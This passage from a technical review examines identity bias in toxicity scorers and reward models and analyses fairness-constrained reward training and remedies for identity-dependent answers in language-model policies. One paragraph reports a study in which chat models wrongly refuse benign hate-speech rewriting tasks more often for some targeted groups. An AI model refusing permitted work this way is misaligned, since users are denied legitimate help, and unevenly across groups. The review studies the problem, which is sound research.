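This is likely to happen in any successful safety training because flags become less reliable as harmful text becomes rarer. Suppose a scorer catches 90 per cent of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If 30 per cent of a model's output is harmful, 89 per cent of the flags are correct. Once training has cut the harmful share to 1 per cent, only 15 per cent are correct, even if the scorer's error rates stay the same. Further training against that scorer then mostly removes harmless text,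 and if the false positives fall on text associated with one group, that group's harmless text is what training removes.

Automatic scores also exaggerated a difference between dialects. After filtering, the chance that Perspective would rate at least one of 25 continuations as toxic was 22 per cent for prompts in African American English and 14 per cent for those in mainstream English. Human raters found similar, very low levels of toxicity for both, although they rated only 100 continuations for each.

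Welbl and colleagues warn against relying on loss to detect bias. Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts about women and accepts everything else. A text about women can become up to 100 times rarer, but if it is 100 tokens long, its loss rises by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046 per token. The same problem arises in reward training. At a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.46 in harm scores makes one story about 100 times less likely relative to another, but over 100 tokens that change averages only about 0.046 per token. To check whether a model has stopped writing about a group, a developer should sample its answers and count how many mention that group.

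*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in more recent chat models. When asked to rewrite hate speech without the hate, they refuse more often if it targets nationality, religion or political ideology. Doing the rewrite through another language cut these mistaken refusals from 11.8 to 1.1 per cent, which suggests that surface wording triggers many of them. The study doesn't show that a reward model was responsible.

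### A reward model that also recognises identities

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, used reinforcement learning with a reward model designed to reduce identity bias. They trained one network on six tasks, again with data from Civil Comments. One output predicted whether a comment was toxic, and another predicted the kind of toxicity. The other four predicted which genders, religions, races and sexual orientations it mentioned.

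Training the network to recognise identities was meant to make it less likely to mistake them for toxicity. The training loss does not guarantee this. The toxicity output shares its internal representation with the identity outputs, so it could also use identity as evidence of harm.

They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 with the toxicity output as the reward and a KL penalty, whose weight β started at 0.1 and then adapted to keep the divergence near 18 nats. They then tested the model by having it continue Wikipedia sentences about different groups, 20 times each. The table shows the share of sentences for which at least one of the 20 continuations got a Perspective score of 0.5 or more.

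| Subject of the prompt | Toxic continuation, before | Toxic continuation, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 2.2% | 71 | 78 |
| Men | 43% | 2.0% | 73 | 76 |
| European Americans | 37% | 1.8% | 84 | 83 |
| African Americans | 45% | 1.8% | 83 | 78 |
| Asian Americans | 37% | 3.4% | 81 | 79 |
| Latino Americans | 43% | 2.0% | 81 | 74 |
| Religions | 45% | 2.0% | 71 | 95 |

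The training nearly eliminated toxic continuations for every group, and perplexity barely changed except on religion, where it rose by a third. This perplexity seems to be measured on the model's own continuations, whereas Xu's was measured on existing tweets. It would therefore measure how natural the continuations are, and a model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned Islam could still score well.

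It is also unclear how much the identity tasks contributed. As a classifier, the six-task network caught 90 per cent of toxic comments, compared with 71 per cent for a network trained on toxicity alone, and its flags were more often right. But Faal and colleagues didn't report false positive rates by identity, and they didn't train a policy with the single-task network. The comparison that would isolate the effect of a less biased reward is therefore missing. (They did try removing the KL penalty, after which the model got stuck repeating phrases such as "the relationship with the relationship".)

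### Three fairness constraints

A more direct test trains reward models under different fairness criteria and compares them. In February 2026, *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* did this with three constraints. Let p be the reward model's probability that the response a person chose beats the one they rejected, and let S be the person's group. The constraints require these averages to be the same, within some tolerance, for every group:

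- demographic parity: E[ p | S ];
- equalized odds: E[ p | S, Y ], where Y is 1 if the reward model ranks the pair correctly and 0 if it doesn't;
- counterfactual fairness: E[ p | S, U ], where U is an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age.

These definitions differ from the usual ones. Equalized odds normally conditions on the truth, but here it conditions on Y, which depends on the reward model's own ranking. A model whose p is always 0.9 when it ranks a pair correctly and 0.1 when it doesn't would pass even if it got 10 per cent of pairs wrong for one group and 30 per cent for another.

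The "counterfactual" constraint is demographic parity within each value of U. If U is age and S is gender, the model must be as confident on average about young men's choices as about young women's, and likewise for older people. The constraint doesn't involve swapping an identity to see whether the score changes, as a counterfactual test would, so a reward model could satisfy it and fail every swap test.

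The method trains with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for violating the constraint, and it raises the penalty's weight for as long as the violation persists. To save computation, it compares each group only with a single reference group, so two other groups can differ from each other by up to the sum of their tolerances.

The training data came from PRISM, a collection of preferences that records each participant's background, so its groups are groups of raters. The tests, BBQ and HolisticBias, concern groups named in a text. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions, many of which give too little information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Its bias score for these ambiguous questions is positive when a model leans towards stereotypes and zero when it has no bias. HolisticBias has prompts that mention many kinds of identity, and another classifier scored the toxicity of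 the responses.

| Model | Constraint | Correct on ambiguous BBQ questions | Bias on those questions | HolisticBias toxicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 63.9% | 14.7 | 0.71 |
| | Demographic parity | 63.2% | 6.8 | 0.46 |
| | Equalized odds | 63.7% | 13.0 | 0.19 |
| | "Counterfactual" | 62.9% | 10.6 | 0.36 |
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 42.1% | 11.9 | 1.01 |
| | Demographic parity | 46.6% | 9.2 | 0.95 |
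| | Equalized odds | 44.0% | 10.9 | 0.93 |
| | "Counterfactual" | 45.9% | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | None | 59.0% | 11.4 | 0.95 |
| | Demographic parity | 59.2% | 9.1 | 0.91 |
| | Equalized odds | 57.7% | 10.9 | 0.91 |
| | "Counterfactual" | 58.9% | 8.0 | 0.94 |

No constraint was best for every model and measure. Equalized odds reduced BBQ bias the least for all three models, but it gave the lowest toxicity for Gemma and Phi. Demographic parity more than halved Gemma's BBQ bias, while the "counterfactual" constraint reduced bias slightly more than parity did for the other two models.

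The rows marked "None" give results for the original language models. An ordinary reward model trained on the same PRISM data would have been a better comparison, because some of the improvement may come from the preference data rather than from any fairness constraint. Wang and colleagues included such a control when they tested their causal reward model.

The experiments also involved no reinforcement learning. For BBQ, the reward model scored the possible answers and the highest-scoring one was chosen. For HolisticBias, it picked the best of ten responses from the original model, and the ratio compares the toxicity of these picks with that of ordinary samples. (It is unclear why the original models, which were used without a fair reward model, have ratios other than 1.) Gemma's large improvement under equalized odds was therefore measured with best-of-ten selection, and a trained policy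 might not show it.

### Does a fair reward give a fair policy?

For trained policies, *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* relies on a theorem that a policy trained with the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward from the same data, apart from a small error term. The proof starts from the fact that a larger gap between the rewards of two responses produces a larger gap between their probabilities. It concludes that a smaller difference between groups in the reward must produce a smaller one in the policy.

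That step fails, because the constraints concern averages and the conversion from rewards to probabilities is not linear. Suppose each prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference model. If the reward model prefers the better response with probability p, the best policy writes it with probability

p^(1/β) / ( p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β) ).

With β = 0.5, p rises from 0.85 to 0.970. We can now compare a reward model that satisfies demographic parity with one that doesn't, using two groups with two prompts each.

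| Reward model | p for group 1 | p for group 2 | Gap in average p | Gap in the policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies parity | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.99, 0.71 | 0 | 0.041 |
| Violates parity | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.029 |

In the first row, 0.99 can hardly rise further and 0.71 rises only to 0.857, so group 2's average is 0.928. In the second row, both 0.80s become 0.941. The reward model with no gap between the groups therefore produces the less fair policy.

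This invalidates the proof but doesn't quite refute the theorem, because the two reward models in the example didn't come from training on the same data. The theorem may still hold for some rewards that the method produces. It holds for parity in this simple two-response case when β is 1, because the policy's probability then equals p. But developers often use a much smaller β, and the paper gives no sound reason to assume that parity carries over.

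The paper also proves that training can increase a policy's unfairness by at most √(2 · KL), where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference model. Because a gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1, this bound is informative only when KL is below 0.5, meaning the policy has barely changed from the reference model. Faal's team aimed for a KL of 18 nats, at which the bound is 6.

A fairness condition on individual prompts works better than one on averages. If two prompts differ only in identity, have the same reward gaps between responses, and get the same response probabilities from the reference model, then the optimal policy also gives them the same response probabilities for every β.

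### How ordinary training made answers depend on identity

In work from October 2026, Demir and colleagues tracked a policy during reinforcement learning with a reward model that lacks this property. The reward model was Skywork, an open model that scores the general quality of answers. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether someone is black or white, or female or male. A language model labelled each pair using rules that the researchers wrote with domain experts.

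| Label | What it means | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Both prompts should get the same advice | Cooking instructions | 1,737 |
| Dependent | A correct answer has to differ | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is reasonable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

On invariant pairs, the reward model scored the same response higher under the white prompt 69 per cent of the time and under the male prompt 74 per cent. This general preference cancels out in training, but the extra reward for responses written for the given prompt does not.

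Responses to the white prompt scored 0.33 higher when paired with that prompt than with the black prompt. Responses to the black prompt also scored higher when paired with the white prompt, but by 0.15. For gender, the corresponding figures were 0.38 and 0.09. The reward gap between the two sets of responses therefore changed by 0.18 with the stated race and by 0.29 with the stated gender. An invariant reward model would show no change. None of these responses contained words for race or gender, so the reward model's scores depended on subtler differences in content or style.

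The researchers first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model on 10,000 conversations with no mention of a person. This made the policy nearly invariant, though not very helpful. They then trained it on only invariant pairs for 1,000 steps, using GRPO with a β of 0.001.

Ordinary training raised the reward on new prompts but also made the answers more dependent on identity. By the end, it produced a larger gap than any alternative tested on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people of different groups, such as whether to approve a loan. Accuracy also fell on questions where the right answer was to treat groups equally. Three language models acting as judges gave the answers lower marks for consistent substance and tone, for assumed ability, and for not commenting on race or gender unprompted.

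The judges' marks are noisy. Each judge saw one response at a time and had to imagine how it would read for the other group, and the judges agreed only modestly beyond chance (a weighted kappa of 0.26 for these pairs). But a comparison based on rewards supports the same conclusion. Before training, under a given group's prompt, answers written for that group scored about as well as answers written for the other group with the identity words swapped. After ordinary training, the answers written for that group scored clearly higher.

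BBQ showed none of this. Its bias score for ambiguous questions fell after ordinary training, so a developer who checked only BBQ would have concluded that training reduced bias.

*Aligning to What?* (2025) studied covert racial bias, which appears when a model isn't told someone's race but may infer it, for instance from dialect. Models seemed to acquire these biases in their first training on large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning from human feedback didn't meaningfully change them, whichever method, dataset or base model the researchers used. This is compatible with the finding from Demir's team, because they measured differences that appeared after the policy had learned to answer without any mention of people, and mostly used prompts that stated the identity outright.

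Skywork scored helpfulness, not harm, so applying these results to safety rewards is an inference. The same mechanism should apply, because GRPO removes only the part of the reward that is constant within a prompt, whatever the reward measures. If a safety reward model gave cautious answers a bonus when a user mentioned being Muslim, a policy trained on it could learn to be more cautious with Muslims. The experiment didn't test whether actual safety reward models have such a bias, or in which direction.

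### Four remedies

All four remedies compare the two prompts in an invariant pair, x and x′, during training. τ(y) is response y with its identity words swapped, so that "she can call her doctor" becomes "he can call his doctor". Fixed rules make these swaps. They leave phrases like "Black Friday" unchanged, but can't change names or other indirect cues.

*Response Matching* penalises the policy if the two prompts lead it to predict different next words. This worked well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on full answers. One such model, asked about the role of a "male change management executive", described ordinary management work. For a female executive, it added championing gender inclusion. The two answers began alike and then diverged, since a few inserted words lower the average next-word probability only slightly but can change what follows.

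*Reward Symmetrization* gives a response the average of two rewards:

½ [ r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y)) ].

Swapping the identity words twice restores the original text, so averaging the rewards for the original and swapped versions in theory gives both exactly the same score. But a response whose two versions earn 10 and 2 averages 6 and beats one whose versions both earn 5, so the method doesn't favour answers that suit both groups equally. Models trained with it added unrequested paragraphs about race or gender, perhaps because such paragraphs score well under both prompts. A swap test wouldn't detect this if the paragraphs appeared equally for both groups, but deleting the identity from the prompt would reveal it.

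*Reward Expectation Matching* adds a penalty of ½(μ − μ′)² to bring together μ and μ′, the average rewards of the answers to the two prompts. Answers to the prompt with the higher average lose some credit for scoring well, and answers to the other prompt gain some. The gap can therefore close by lowering the higher average as well as by raising the lower one. Bradley–Terry rewards have no common scale across prompts, so the difference being penalized may be meaningless.

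*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* avoids that problem by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt. Its penalty is

½ ( E[ r(x, y) ] − E[ r(x, τ(y′)) ] )² + ½ ( E[ r(x′, y′) ] − E[ r(x′, τ(y)) ] )²,

where y is an answer to x and y′ an answer to x′. For example, suppose answers written for a woman average 6.0 under the female prompt, and answers written for a man average 5.2 there once their words are swapped. Under the male prompt, the men's answers average 6.4 and the women's, with the words swapped, 5.8. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.6, so the penalty is 0.5. Adding 1 to every reward under the male prompt leaves both gaps unchanged. The simpler method would see its gap grow from 0.4 to 1.4.

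The judges rated this last remedy highest, and its remaining faults were mostly unneeded comments and disclaimers. All four remedies lost little of the reward that ordinary training achieved on new prompts. Doubling the strength of the correction from the chosen setting narrowed the DiscrimEval gap but lowered the reward and the judges' ratings.

The remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none kept the model as invariant as it was before training. This was true even of Reward Symmetrization, which makes the reward exactly invariant for each pair. Under the formula, a perfectly trained policy would then stay as invariant as it began, but real training uses only a sample of responses, and what a network learns from advice about cooking or savings can affect its loan decisions. Returning to the starting model would not be a good outcome, because it was much less helpful.

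### Training on questions where identity matters

A model trained only to ignore identity might also ignore it when it matters. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments with invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts that mentioned no person. They applied a remedy to the pairs labeled invariant, where the model had to be consistent, and used the ordinary reward for everything else.

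Ordinary training throughout lowered the quality of answers to dependent prompts, mainly because of poor judgement and tone. With either Reward Symmetrization or the transformed version of matching, quality stayed close to the starting level. These answers used relevant identity information roughly as much as answers from ordinary training did, and more than the starting model's answers did. On agnostic pairs, which the training left out, both remedies did better than ordinary training, whether the judges rewarded consistency or tailoring. This is encouraging because people will disagree about how to label such pairs.

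Results on multiple-choice tests were less favourable. Models trained with the transformed method answered fewer questions correctly than ordinarily trained models when the groups really did differ, for example in their legal position. The DiscrimEval gap also grew as large with either remedy as with ordinary training. Both remedies had shown an advantage on this test when every training pair was invariant, but mixing in other prompts apparently removed it.
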